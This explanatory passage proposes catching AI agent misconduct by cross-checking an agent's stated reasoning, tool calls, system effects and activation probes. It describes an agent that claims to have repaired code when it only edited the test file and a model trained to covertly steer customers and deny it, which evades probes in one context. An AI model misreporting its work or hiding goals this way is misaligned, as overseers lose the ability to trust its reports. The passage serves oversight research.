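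A contradiction between two records of the same event is stronger evidence than a difference between two opinions about it. Livewire's lie detector worked because both of its process lists should have named the same processes. An AI agent also leaves several accounts of its work, and a monitor could compare them in pairs:

| Comparison | Mismatch that would raise an alarm | Possible innocent explanation |
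|---|---|---|
| Stated reasoning or final message against recorded effects | The agent writes that it repaired the program, but only the test file changed | The repair failed and the agent did not notice |
| Tool call against system events | The logged command is not the one that ran | The harness altered the command by accident |
| The agent's statement against its activations | The agent denies doing anything extra, and a probe scores the denial as false | The probe is responding to the topic of the question |

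Researchers have tested parts of this. METR compared the agents' message board with their transcripts and found a gap in one transcript. AgentSight links a model's requests to what the computer did. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the third comparison with follow-up questions and measured its detection rates.

These tests did not cover an alarm that compares stated reasoning, recorded effects and activations together, so for now it is better regarded as a proposal. Someone would first have to turn the three kinds of evidence into claims that can be compared. A system log might show that a file changed, while the reasoning describes a goal and the probe produces only a number. Mismatches would also have to be rare in ordinary work. In Yang and colleagues' study of coding agents on Windows, one tool sometimes altered commands before they ran, which could cause a mismatch without any misconduct.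 When Bürger and colleagues had a model diagnose thyroid conditions, its reasoning almost never mentioned some of the details that had influenced its answers, so an omission is weaker evidence than a false statement.

Another limit is that comparing a statement with activations can expose a lie only if the model represents the statement as false. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of the free service. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users, which is no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the model, in its role with free users, may in some sense believe that it has no hidden goal.
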